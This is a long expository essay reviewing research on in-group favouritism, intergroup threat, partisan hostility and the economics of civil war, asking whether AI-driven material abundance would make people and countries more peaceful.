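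Experiments that include people with no group help to show whether participants are trying to hold the other group back. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* reports one such experiment, in which researchers simply labelled people A or B. Of the 79 As, 57 treated Bs the same as people with no group, and 70 of the 87 Bs treated As the same as people with no group. Only a few gave the other group less. It seems that a label leads people to favour their own group more readily than it leads them to treat the other group badly.

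### How common is the bias?

Researchers have replicated Tajfel's result many times. In *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (2017), Pechar and Kranton reviewed 84 experiments from 1970 to 2015 in which people divided money, points or other rewards. They included only journal articles, so they may have missed unpublished experiments that found no bias. They also found that students and white, middle-class Westerners were overrepresented among the participants.

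*Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, 2025) is more recent and covers a wider range of countries. It found favouritism in all of them, although the size varied substantially. The study used minimal groups, according to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues. Overall, participants' odds of making a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to their own group. At that ratio, someone who was generous to outsiders half the time would be generous to fellow members about 82 percent of the time.

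In most of these countries, generous people discriminated more than selfish people. This makes sense, because someone who keeps the money regardless of who the other person is cannot discriminate much. If abundance made people more generous, as Bostrom expects, they might give more to everyone and still favor insiders by a larger amount.

Culture also appears to affect how much people favour their own group. Otten cites a comparison in which Americans favoured their own minimal group more than Japanese participants did, partly because the Americans had higher self-esteem. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan for a much larger test, with more than 200 people in each of more than 50 countries. The test would also compare favouritism towards a minimal group with favouritism towards a first cousin and a compatriot, which should better show how much a laboratory label matters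 compared with the groups people live in.

Children show the bias from an early age. Dunham (2018) argues in *Mere Membership* that the bias affects what they learn and remember, which helps entrench it. In an experiment Otten describes, preschool children watched two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. They usually trusted the accurate person to name a new object. But when the accurate person belonged to the other minimal group and the inaccurate one belonged to their own, they no longer trusted the accurate person more.

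It is less clear that favouring one's own made-up group leads to prejudice between real groups. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes*, found the usual bias in a large, racially diverse sample of children, but it was unrelated to their racial preferences. If racial prejudice grew mainly out of a general tendency to favour one's own side, we would expect the children with the strongest tendency to show the most prejudice.

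The bias also varies from person to person. Some people do not discriminate at all, and Pechar and Kranton cite a 2016 study by Kranton and others as evidence of this. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that personality explains only a little of the variation, although people who think society should be a hierarchy consistently discriminate more. How a country treats its neighbours may therefore depend more on who gets into power than on the average citizen.

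### Plenty, windfalls and earned wealth

Pechar and Kranton's review describes a 2010 experiment in which members of low-status groups were less biased when the resources they were dividing seemed unlimited. This supports the forecast that abundance would reduce conflict, at least for low-status groups. The finding does not show whether high-status groups would also become less biased.

A windfall may instead increase favouritism. Gaertner and Insko found in 2000 that people favoured their own group more when they handed out bonuses than when they handed out wages. People may feel bound by fairness when they pay someone for work, but freer to divide unexpected money as they like. Much of the wealth from AI could seem like a bonus, since machines would have done the work.

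Otten summarises an experiment in which Harvey and Bourhis used the board game Monopoly to study rich and poor groups. Members of poor groups favoured their own side whether the difference in wealth came from luck or merit. Members of rich groups favoured their own side strongly only if they had supposedly earned their wealth. If the same is true outside the laboratory, owners of AI companies might share more willingly when they attribute their fortunes to luck, but many probably believe they earned their fortunes.

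Pechar and Kranton found the strongest agreement about two other influences. People discriminate more after an experimenter prompts them to think about loyalty or competition, and less after thinking about equality. They also discriminate more when they identify strongly with their group, for example because they chose it. Pechar and Kranton scored each experiment 1 if the influence increased discrimination, 0 if it did not and 0.5 if the evidence was mixed, then averaged the scores. These averages measure how far researchers agree, not how large the effects are, so a small influence that appeared in every experiment would score higher than a large one that appeared in half.

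In a 1988 experiment included in their review, Diehl found that people discriminated less when the other group was more similar to their own. This goes against Tajfel and Turner's prediction that similar groups try harder to distinguish themselves. Together with Turner's mixed results on arts and science students, Diehl's finding gives less reason to worry that abundance would increase rivalry by making groups more alike.

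Belonging to several groups can also reduce bias. Brown describes an experiment by Deschamps and Doise in which boys and girls played games around a table, and each sex thought it had done better than the other. When the experimenters handed out red and blue pens so that each colour included both boys and girls, this bias disappeared. In later experiments, however, people often became more biased against those who shared neither of their groups. One division can also outweigh the rest. In a study of Muslims and Hindus in Bangladesh, people rated members of their own religion well and members of the other much less well, whatever their nationality or language.

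### Was anything at stake?

Rabbie disputed that Tajfel had removed every material interest. Although a boy could not pay himself, the other boys could pay him. Rabbie and two colleagues argued that members of a minimal group therefore depended on one another, and that each favoured his own group because he expected its other members to favour him in return.

No boy could earn more this way, because the others could not see what he had awarded them and so could not return the favour. But people who are used to exchanging favours within a group might follow the habit even when they gain nothing.

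Durrheim and colleagues review several experiments that tested this account by changing what people could expect from each group. Locksley and colleagues told participants that the other group had favoured them in earlier rounds, and the participants stopped favouring their own group. Rabbie's team told people that they would receive money only from their own group, only from the other group, or from both. People gave most to the group they depended on, even when it was the other group. Karp and colleagues paid everyone a fixed sum, regardless of how much anyone awarded them, and the favouritism disappeared.

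The fixed payment resembles a guaranteed income, so a guaranteed income might also make people more even-handed. But a public payment would depend on politics. If people thought a rival ethnic group would cut it after winning an election, they would still have a strong reason to stick with their own group.

Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can do even better by betraying a partner who cooperates. When both players chose at the same time, people cooperated more with members of their own group. When one player moved first and knew the partner would see that choice before responding, the first player was as cooperative with outsiders as with members of their own group. Yamagishi concluded that people rely on their group when they lack a more direct way to get a favour returned.

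Simpson replied that the first player's choice mostly reflected a fear of betrayal. He looked at players who moved last, who already knew what their partner had done and had nothing to fear. They still favoured their own group, which an expectation of repayment cannot explain. Yamagishi and Mifune then suggested that people were protecting their reputation. In their experiment, one person decided how much money to give another. Givers favoured their own group when both people knew each other's group, but not when the recipient could not know the giver's group.

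Abundance would probably reduce people's need for money more than their concern for reputation. A woman who never has to work again may still want her neighbours to think well of her, and they may expect her to side with them.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. In Gaertner and Insko's experiment, men favoured their own group only when their rewards depended on others, but women favoured theirs either way. In the Monopoly experiment, participants who could pay themselves took the largest share, but still gave more of the rest to their own group than to the other. Both a desire to be paid back and an attachment to the group may motivate people, in proportions that vary from person to person.

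Expectations can also build up through experience. Dorrough and colleagues had members of two real groups play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The players showed no favouritism in the first round, but they increasingly favoured their own group in later rounds as they came to expect cooperation from it.

### Does the task invite competition?

Another objection is that the experimenters practically told people what to do. Participants know only which group each recipient belongs to, and the tables emphasise the difference between the groups. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's view of human nature, points out that participants cannot consider merit, need or past favours, as people usually do when they share things. They may realise that the researchers are interested in groups and respond accordingly.

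Having exactly two groups may make the bias worse. An experiment in *The minimal group paradigm* compared the usual two groups with three, and found no significant bias with three. Two groups may seem more like opponents in a match because they divide more neatly into "us" and "them". This is only one experiment, though, and a nonsignificant result does not prove that there was no bias.

Tajfel first explained his results in a similar way. Durrheim and colleagues note that, before he settled on self-esteem as the explanation, he thought the boys were following social expectations about how to behave in a group. On that view, boys who had grown up with school teams saw the situation as a contest between teams but also knew they ought to be fair, so their awards were a compromise.

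Some later findings are hard to explain as attempts to please the experimenter. In reaction-time tests, people who have just joined a minimal group associate it with good things more quickly than they do the other group. Otten also describes two studies by Greenaway and colleagues in which participants built an object better from written instructions when they thought a member of their own group had written them. A participant might give the other group less money to please the experimenter, but would be much less likely to build something badly for that reason. After critics complained that Tajfel's tables did not measure each motive separately, other researchers redesigned the tables and got the same basic result.

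The objection may matter less for politics than for psychology. If people compete because someone has presented a choice as "us against them", they can do so outside the laboratory too. Politicians and newspapers often present choices that way, and many people in rich societies would be willing to do the same.

There is some evidence that people can resist the suggestion. In *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, Maeda and Hashimoto (2020) had participants play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants who decided intuitively favoured their own group, but those who first had to think about either the other person's feelings or the rational choice did not. Governments have more time to think than these participants did, but officials may use it to justify what they already wanted to do.

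### Favouritism without groups

Recent experiments question whether people need to be divided into groups before they share out money unequally. In Tajfel's experiments, two boys in the same group also appeared to have something in common, such as a liking for Klee. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, tested the effect of having something in common without assigning anyone to a group. In seven experiments, more than 1,400 people estimated quantities, chose between paintings or flipped a coin. Each participant then awarded money to other people, knowing only how those people had chosen or how their coins had landed.

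Participants still gave more to people whose result matched their own. In the simpler tasks, they gave 43.1 percent more, so someone who gave $1 to a person with a different result would typically give about $1.43 to a person with the same one. One experiment used coin flips to compare the new method directly with the old one, with 238 people for each method. Ramsey reports in *Group bias and discrimination* that the results were similar in kind whether or not the researchers mentioned groups.

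Deschrijver and Ramsey suggest that people may find any mismatch with another person slightly unpleasant, though they do not deny that group identity matters too. If they are right, some of the favouritism psychologists attributed to pride in one's group may have been a preference for similar people. That would make the Klee and Kandinsky experiments weaker evidence for social identity theory. It would not strengthen the case that abundance would end favouritism, because people with everything they needed would still differ in taste and luck.

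## When does favouring one's own group become hostility?

People can favour their own group without wishing anyone else harm. Parents who save for their daughter's education don't usually hate other people's children. Brewer argued that love of one's own group and hatred of another are separate, and that the first often exists without the second. If she is right, a rich society could be full of favouritism and still be fairly peaceful, as long as nothing turned the favouritism into hostility.

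### Loyalty without an enemy

Brewer starts from the fact that people depend on one another for food, information and help. Helping everybody would be risky, because many people would never return the favour. People therefore mostly help those who belong to the same group and accept the same duty to help, including members they have never met. Such a group needs a boundary so that its members know whom to trust, but it doesn't need an enemy. Its members can regard outsiders with indifference, sympathy or even admiration. As one informant in her cross-cultural research put it, "We have our ways and they have their ways."

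Favouritism can still do a lot of damage. Brewer cites research in the United States and Europe suggesting that subtle racism is mostly a lack of warmth towards minorities rather than strong dislike. When it is unclear whether they should help, people are less likely to help an outsider than a member of their own group. They are also less likely to excuse an outsider's bad behaviour. An employer who hires only friends of friends could shut out a minority for decades without disliking anyone.

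Abundance would make some of this favouritism less harmful. Someone who lost a job to the boss's nephew would still have a home and a doctor. Abundance would help less with things that stay scarce, such as a seat on the country's highest court.

### Handing out penalties

In most experiments on minimal groups, people share out something pleasant, usually money. Amélie Mummendey, Sabine Otten and their colleagues had people share out something unpleasant, such as a harsh noise. In a review of this work, *Positive–Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination*, Mummendey and Otten (1998) report that a trivial label was enough to make people favour their own group when they gave out good things, but not when they gave out bad ones.

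They attribute the difference to a combination of social norms, ways of thinking and motives. Under these norms, someone who gives a stranger a slightly smaller bonus can tell himself he was being generous to a teammate, but he would find it harder to justify giving her extra punishment because she prefers Kandinsky to Klee.

Buhl (1999) combined the results of dozens of experiments and found that people still favoured their own group when they gave out penalties or negative ratings, though less than when they gave out rewards or positive ratings. The difference between rewards and penalties was especially large when people divided resources and when they belonged to a minority. Brewer's claim that the bias essentially disappears when people give out penalties is therefore too strong.

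### A game that separates love from hate

Harming outsiders is often the only way to help one's own side, as in a war over territory. An observer then can't tell whether a volunteer wants to protect his neighbours or to kill the enemy. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game to distinguish these motives.

Two groups of three people play for money. Each player receives ten tokens and can keep each one or put it into one of two pools. A kept token pays its owner 2 units of money. A token in the harmless pool pays 1 unit to each member of the player's own group, including the player. A token in the harmful pool does the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

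| What a player does with one token | Player gets | Own group gets in total | Other group gets in total | Own group's lead grows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Puts it in the harmless pool | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Puts it in the harmful pool | 1 | 3 | −3 | 6 |

Contributing to either pool costs the player 1 unit and makes the group as a whole 1 unit richer, so a player who wants to help teammates has no reason to prefer one pool to the other. A player should choose the harmful pool if they want the other group to suffer, or if they only want to be as far ahead as possible, since each token contributed there brings twice the lead.

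Players put almost all their contributions into the harmless pool. When group members could talk among themselves beforehand, they contributed more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people mainly want to beat the other group. The boys in Tajfel's experiments had sometimes seemed to give up money to stay ahead, but these players could have doubled their lead at no extra cost and mostly chose not to.

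Halevy and colleagues compared these results with an older version of the game that had only the harmful pool. In that version, people could help their own group only by hurting the other, so their contributions may have looked more hostile than they were. When groups later played repeatedly, giving them the harmless option significantly reduced conflict. Abundance could have a similar effect if it gave people more ways to help their own group without harming anyone else. For example, a government that could feed its citizens from its own automated farms wouldn't have to seize a neighbour's fields.

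Strangers who have just met in a laboratory have no grievances, though. In *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) had football fans and supporters of political parties play the game. They were also generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when the division between the groups was moral. Weisel and Böhm then changed the second pool so that it helped the other group instead of harming it. Players could then express hatred by refusing to help, and worse relations between the groups led to more refusals.

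The result matters for a world where one country has far more than it needs. Its citizens might never support an attack on a country they disliked, yet refuse to send it medicine that would cost them almost nothing. Refusing could kill a great many people, even though it wouldn't be violence and wouldn't count as hostility in the game's original form.

### How loyalty can turn hostile

Brewer thought that love of one's own group could lead to hatred of other groups. Some of the dangers she described come from competition, but others would remain even if material goods were plentiful.

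Members of large groups often come to see their customs as morally right for everyone. They then feel contempt, not just indifference, toward outsiders who live differently. Closer contact may turn that contempt into hatred. Cheap travel and large-scale migration would make such contact harder to avoid.

Groups that share values may also become rivals because they compete to be best at the same things. Leaders can make these tensions worse by stirring up fear of outsiders to gain or keep power. Brewer states that such processes can produce hostility even without a real conflict over material resources.

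She also doubted Sherif's remedy of giving groups a common goal. A common goal further unites people who already trust each other, but two groups that distrust each other may become more anxious when they have to cooperate, because each could exploit the other. People may also fear that working together will blur the line between the groups. The boys at Robbers Cave don't seem to have minded much, but they had been enemies for only a few days. Groups with a longer history of conflict might need some protection against betrayal before a shared project could bring them together.

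Competition and fear do matter in Brewer's account, though. She describes a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing, in which group loyalty went with hostility only where people perceived a conflict. Those who identified more strongly with their own group tended to think worse of Afrikaners, whom they saw as opponents, but no better or worse of English-speaking whites or of whites in general.

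### Threats to goods and threats to a way of life

Psychologists who study perceived threats usually distinguish realistic threats, which endanger a group's wealth, power or safety, from symbolic threats, which endanger its values, identity or way of life. *Understanding intergroup violence justification*, a study of Israeli society, gives competition for jobs and social services as examples of realistic threats and the dilution of a group's culture as an example of a symbolic one. A resident who fears that newcomers will fill the local hospital feels a realistic threat, while one who fears that nobody on her street will celebrate Christmas feels a symbolic threat.

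Material abundance could remove many realistic threats, although a hostile army would still pose one. Abundance has no obvious effect on symbolic threats. Whether it would bring peace therefore depends on how much hostility comes from each kind of threat.

Research supports considering both realistic and symbolic threats. *Intergroup threat and outgroup attitudes* (Riek, Mania and Gaertner, 2006) combined 95 samples and found that people who perceived more threat of either kind had more negative attitudes to the group in question. The same was true of three related worries, such as anxiety about meeting members of the other group. The strength of some of these links depended on the other group's status.

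Experiments give some evidence that both kinds of threat cause ill will. Victoria Esses and colleagues had Canadian students read one of two editorials about a new group of immigrants. One editorial stressed that the immigrants were finding work even though jobs were scarce. Students who read it had less favourable attitudes towards the immigrants and were less willing to support programmes to help them. Nyla Branscombe and Daniel Wann showed American women a film clip of a boxing match between an American and a Russian. Those who saw the American lose wanted more distance from Russians, even though they had lost no money.

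The kind of threat that matters most may depend on whether a group is a majority or a minority. Nicole Tausch and colleagues surveyed Hindu and Muslim students at one Indian university. Symbolic threat was important for the Hindus, who are the national majority, while realistic threat was important for the Muslims, who are a minority. If this pattern is common, prosperity might reassure minorities but do little to calm majorities who fear for their culture.

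People also respond to threats they misjudge. *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory* describes German research in which the share of immigrants people thought lived around them predicted negative attitudes, but the actual share did not. It also cites evidence that real hardship worsens attitudes because people blame national problems on outsiders. Abundance might therefore help by giving people fewer problems to blame on outsiders, even if they still overestimated the number of immigrants.

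Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show which attitude causes the other. People may dislike immigrants because they think immigrants take jobs, or they may think so because they already dislike immigrants. Walter Stephan and Lausanne Renfro, who helped develop the theory of intergroup threat, conceded that it was "circular" in this sense. The experiments avoid this problem, but reading an editorial for a few minutes is very different from living through a recession.

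### Money and culture in views on immigration

Immigration is a useful test case because people often say that immigrants take jobs or use up public money. If people opposed immigration mainly because of personal competition, workers should object most to immigrants who could do their jobs.

People's views on immigration mostly do not follow their own financial interests. A doctor thinking only of her salary should welcome foreign cleaners and resist foreign doctors. But in a 2010 survey experiment, Jens Hainmueller and Michael Hiscox found that both more and less educated Americans strongly preferred highly skilled immigrants to less skilled ones. Hainmueller and Daniel Hopkins reviewed about 100 studies in *Public Attitudes Toward Immigration* (2014) and concluded that people's own economic circumstances explained little of their views. Worries about the effect on the nation as a whole,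 especially on its culture, explained much more.

This counts against the simple view that people would welcome immigrants once their own bills were paid. But people who worry about the nation may worry about its finances as well as its culture, and an enormous national surplus could remove the financial worry. The preference for skilled immigrants could partly reflect a belief that they pay more in tax than they cost the government.

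Sympathy also affects attitudes to migrants. *A Meta-Analysis of Attitudes Towards Migrants and Displaced Persons* (Weber, Stoop and colleagues, 2025) found that people generally view those who flee a conflict more favourably than those who move for economic reasons, with climate migrants in between. Refugees need houses and school places as much as economic migrants do, so a judgement about who needs help can explain the difference more easily than competition for those things can.

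### Groups compete harder than individuals

A person who is reasonable alone may be less so when acting for a group. Psychologists have studied this mostly with the prisoner's dilemma. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) used a version in which each side earned 60 credits if both cooperated and 40 if both competed. If only one competed, it earned 80 and the other earned 20.

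The 398 participants, all undergraduates at the University of Southampton, each chose once whether to compete. Some believed they were dealing with another student. Others believed they were in a group of about ten dealing with another group, and that a majority vote would decide their group's choice. When the two sides had equal power, 43 percent of the individuals and 69 percent of the group members chose to compete. Across all versions of the game, including those with unequal power, the figures were 63 and 74 percent.

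Groups may compete more than individuals because they are more afraid or because they are greedier. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* describes how researchers have tried to separate these motives by varying the size of each side. Facing a larger opponent should increase fear, while belonging to a larger group should increase greed. In earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, cooperation was lowest when three people faced three others and highest when two individuals faced each other. When a group faced an individual, both sides cooperated at intermediate levels, which suggests that both motives contribute.

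In Wildschut and Insko's experiment, group members distrusted their opponents more than individuals did, and cared more about outearning them. Only this desire to win closely matched the pattern of who competed. It was also higher among players whose choices had more effect on the outcome than their opponent's. These stronger players competed 80 percent of the time, against 65 percent for the weaker ones. The researchers measured the desire to win but didn't change it, so they could not be sure that it caused the competition. But the finding is a reason to worry about a world in which AI gives one group a large advantage, because the stronger players cared more about winning than the weaker ones did.

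People also compete because they think their own side expects it. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) placed 236 women in cubicles on two sides of a laboratory and told some that they would later discuss their decisions with the others on their side. The table gives the share of competitive choices.

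| | Expected to discuss the decision | Decision stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 14% | 17% |
| Members of a group | 50% | 26% |

In private, the difference between individuals and group members was small enough to be due to chance. About half the group members thought their teammates wanted them to compete, whether or not they expected to meet them, but expecting a meeting made them more likely to act on that belief. Politicians and diplomats nearly always have to explain themselves to their own side, so they may drive a harder bargain than they or their voters would choose in private, even when there is plenty to share.

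In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that the difference between groups and individuals was larger when the two sides' interests clashed severely than when they clashed mildly. This gives some support to Hassabis and Drexler, since abundance could make many clashes milder. The difference was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent answer each move in kind than when the opponent always cooperated. A group that knows it will be treated as it treats its opponent has less to gain from greed, which is a reason to pair generosity with some ability to retaliate.

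### Party politics in rich countries

Material need does not easily explain hostility between supporters of rival parties in rich countries. Most of them have enough to eat, and they often live in the same towns and speak the same language. Brewer expected hostility to be greater where one division splits a society into two large groups. The United States fits that description better than countries with many parties do.

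In *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015), Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans which of two fictional school-leavers should receive a scholarship. Each application mentioned the student's role in a party's youth club. About four in five Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party, and most did so even when the other student had better grades. Party affected their choices more than race did in a parallel test. Iyengar and Westwood suggest that Americans face strong social pressure not to express racial hostility but little pressure to hide contempt for the other party.

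They interpret the result mainly as animosity. But there was only one scholarship, so nobody could help one student without turning down the other. As in the older version of Halevy's game, the choice does not show whether people wanted to reward an ally or punish an opponent.

Party rivalry also has real stakes. The winners set taxes, appoint judges and decide who may have an abortion, so a supporter can dislike the other party because of what it would do. AI could make everyone rich without settling any dispute about abortion, and there would be much more government money to fight over.

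Prosperity by itself does not seem to reduce this hostility. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2024) measured how much more warmly people in 12 rich countries felt towards their own party than towards the others over four decades. All 12 countries became richer over the period, but the gap grew in six, most of all in the United States, and shrank in the other six, including Germany and Sweden.

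Partisans' feelings towards each other can therefore improve or worsen as an economy grows. We cannot tell from this comparison what would have happened without growth, or with a far larger increase in wealth than any country has seen. Other things changed too, such as the news media and the distribution of income, and 12 countries are too few to separate their effects. The American increase does involve real dislike, because it came mostly from colder feelings towards the other party rather than warmer feelings towards one's own.

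### Status or money in the 2016 election

In *Status Threat, Not Economic Hardship, Explains the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018), Diana Mutz used surveys of the same people in 2012 and 2016 to examine whether hardship or fear of losing status led Americans to vote for Donald Trump. People whose finances had worsened were not noticeably more likely to move towards Trump. Changes in people's views on issues such as trade and China predicted their votes better. Mutz concluded that members of dominant groups, such as white Americans and Christians, felt their position at home was threatened, and that many Americans felt the same about their country's position in the world.

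If she was right, a large government cheque would not have removed these voters' grievance. It could have made things worse if it had raised the standing of groups they feared were overtaking them.

The sociologist Stephen Morgan (2018) reanalysed Mutz's data in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* and argued that several of the attitudes she treated as signs of status threat could equally reflect material interests. A steelworker who objects to Chinese imports may care about America's place in the world, or he may want to keep his job. Morgan concluded that the surveys could not establish which motive mattered more, and that Mutz's evidence on how people changed over time was consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status threat.

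His criticism seems right about what the data can support. Mutz gave good evidence that a recent fall in personal income was not the main reason people switched to Trump, but people can vote on their economic interests before they have lost anything. The dispute does not settle how much of this anger an abundant economy would remove. Voting for a candidate is also very different from wishing harm on people who vote for another.

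### From dislike to attack

Even strong dislike seldom makes people want to hurt someone. In *The Limits of Partisan Prejudice*, Lelkes and Westwood (2017) found that Americans who most disliked the other party were more inclined than milder partisans to avoid its supporters and to want special treatment for their own side, but no more likely to harm opponents deliberately. Weisel and Böhm found a similar pattern among football fans, who withheld help from people they disliked more readily than they hurt them.

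Surveys can overstate support for violence. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence*, Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. Someone who says that violence is sometimes justified may be thinking of self-defence, or may be answering without reading the question.

Averages can also understate the risk of violence, because an attack needs only a few willing people. If one adult in 10,000 were prepared to kill for a party, a survey of 2,000 people would probably include none of them, yet a country with 250 million adults would have 25,000. Whether they acted would depend much more on their leaders, their weapons and the police than on how warmly the average voter felt about the other side.

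## Do people and countries become more peaceful as they grow richer?

Rich countries almost never have civil wars, and people who grew up in fast-growing economies are slightly less inclined to see the world as zero-sum. Both facts give some support to the forecast that abundance would reduce conflict. But countries that become rich usually also get better police, more schools and more trade, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace comes from the wealth.

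### Growing up with growth

If scarcity makes life feel zero-sum, as Hassabis suggests, people whose families have prospered should see it that way less often. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, tested this on about 20,400 US residents. They asked whether some people gain at others' expense between citizens and non-citizens, between countries that trade with each other, between ethnic groups, and between income classes. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with an average of about 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

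Respondents also rated the income of their own household and those of earlier generations on a five-step scale from "far below average" to "far above average". For each step a family had climbed between one generation and the next, the zero-sum index was about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. This link came mainly from families that had risen, as respondents whose families had fallen were not clearly more zero-sum.

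These answers concern a family's rank, though, not how much it could buy. If AI made every family ten times richer, their ranks would stay the same. Among people with the same relative income today, those whose families had risen to it thought in less zero-sum terms, so children born into an abundant world might not learn whatever their grandparents had learned from becoming rich.

The growth of a whole economy is closer to what AI might bring. Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which covers 72 countries, to examine how zero-sum thinking related to economic growth in the first 20 years of people's lives. People who had experienced faster growth were less zero-sum, but the difference was small. An economy that grows by 5 percent a year for 20 years ends up about 2.7 times as large as one that does not grow, and that much extra growth was associated with a zero-sum index only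 about 0.02 lower.

A zero-sum outlook is also different from hostility. Americans who scored high on the index wanted tighter limits on immigration, but they also wanted more redistribution to the poor and more affirmative action for women and Black Americans. Black respondents scored higher than any other racial group, and those who reported enslaved ancestors scored higher still. Slavery enriched some people at the expense of others, so these respondents' outlook may reflect their families' history.

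### Who is willing to fight?

Prosperity may make people less willing to risk their lives in war. Ronald Inglehart, Bi Puranen and Christian Welzel argued this in their 2015 paper *Declining willingness to fight for one's country*, using three decades of surveys covering 90 percent of the world's population. They found that as life became more secure and offered more opportunities, people became more tolerant of diversity and less willing to fight for their country. They think this change helps explain why the major powers have not fought one another since 1945. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, acceptance of homosexuality was ten times as high in societies with many opportunities, and acceptance of divorce was three times as high.

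People who tell an interviewer they would not fight may still do so if their country is invaded, and Clingendael Spectator's *Who are willing to fight for their country, and why?* notes that later research has qualified the argument. Citizens' reluctance also restrains a government only if it needs them as soldiers. The *Global Peace Index 2026*, a yearly ranking of 163 countries by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney, reports that the average country's military personnel fell from 638 per 100,000 people in 2008 to 518 now. The institute attributes the fall to changes in military technology. World military spending, however, has risen for ten years in a row. A government that fought mainly with machines could go to war without asking many of its citizens to risk anything.

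### Income and civil war

The strongest evidence that wealth makes countries more peaceful comes from civil wars. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) studies the civil wars that broke out between 1945 and 1999. The table gives its estimates for three otherwise typical countries that differ only in income.

| Income per person, in 1985 dollars | Where this ranks | Chance that a civil war starts within ten years |
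|---|---|---|
| $573 | 10th percentile | 18% |
| $1,995 | Median | 11% |
| $9,505 | 90th percentile | 1% |

On average, $1,000 less income per person was associated with 41 percent higher odds of a civil war starting in any given year. The link was nearly as strong among the former colonies of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so it was not just a difference between the West and everywhere else.

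It also held for ethnic wars alone. Ethnically diverse countries had more civil wars than others, but the difference disappeared once Fearon and Laitin took income into account. They point out that ethnic differences and grievances are too common to explain why some countries have civil wars and most do not. The many diverse countries at peace are a problem for any claim that group identity is enough to cause a war, though Tajfel and Turner never made that claim.

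Collier and Hoeffler reached a similar result in *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (2004), which divided the years from 1965 to 1999 into five-year periods. A civil war began in 52 of the 750 periods they examined. Their estimates imply that doubling a country's income roughly halves the odds of a civil war starting. An average country had an 11.5 percent chance of a civil war starting within five years, and one more percentage point of economic growth lowered this to 10.4 percent. For a country that had just ended a civil war, the risk was about 32 percent and fell by roughly one point with each year of peace.

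Researchers disagree about why income matters. Collier and Hoeffler think people who can earn a good living have more to lose by joining a rebellion. Fearon and Laitin emphasize the government's strength more, because a richer state can usually afford better police and soldiers, and roads to get them into the hills where rebels hide. They concede that their data cannot fully separate these explanations.

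The two explanations have different implications for an abundant world. A wage discourages rebellion because people lose it when they leave work to fight. A public payment that people receive whether or not they work would not have this effect, unless the government cut off rebels. People would still have a comfortable life to lose, but they would also have plenty of free time in which to fight.

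If Fearon and Laitin are right, abundance would prevent civil wars mainly by making governments better at finding and defeating rebels. Some of those governments would deserve to be overthrown. Cheap technology could also help the rebels. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025.

### Does poverty cause the wars?

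War also makes countries poorer. The institute estimates that violence cost the ten most affected countries an average of 23.4 percent of national income in 2025, compared with 2.2 percent in the ten least affected. To test whether rising income reduces conflict, researchers therefore need to study changes in income that war could not have caused.

In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to test whether slower growth leads to civil conflict. The median country in sub-Saharan Africa irrigates only 1 percent of its cropland, so drought cuts incomes, and war doesn't cause drought. They estimated how much each country's growth changed with its rainfall, then tested whether conflict followed the part of growth that rainfall could explain. Their data covered 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, and 27 percent of the country-years had a civil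 conflict that killed at least 25 people in battle. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points. Miguel later gave a slightly lower figure, up to ten points, in NBER's *Economic Shocks, Weather, and Civil War*.

The richer African countries in the sample were not clearly better protected against these shocks than the poorer ones. This counts slightly against the idea that wealth makes a country resilient, although none was rich by world standards.

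The economist Antonio Ciccone disputed the result in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the original paper. Rainfall can drop from one year to the next because the second year was dry or because the first was unusually wet. Ciccone argued that the link came from the unusually wet years, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on drought and hunger.

Ciccone accepts that economic shocks can start wars. In *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* (2020), he found that falls in the world prices of countries' exports had caused civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa and in a much wider sample. Bazzi and Blattman had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. Part of the disagreement is over whether to hold each commodity's share of a country's exports fixed when calculating the price shock.

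If Ciccone is right, making goods abundant could be dangerous for the countries that sell them. Asteroid mining that made copper nearly free would benefit most of the world, but it would ruin a government that paid its teachers and soldiers with revenue from copper exports.

Studies of shocks cannot show whether being rich for a long time makes a country peaceful. In *Poverty and Civil War*, Djankov and Reynal-Querol (2010) addressed this by comparing each country with itself at other times, a method economists call country fixed effects. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its mountains or its colonial past. The link between income and civil war then disappeared. They concluded that historical events had shaped both a country's income and its risk of war.

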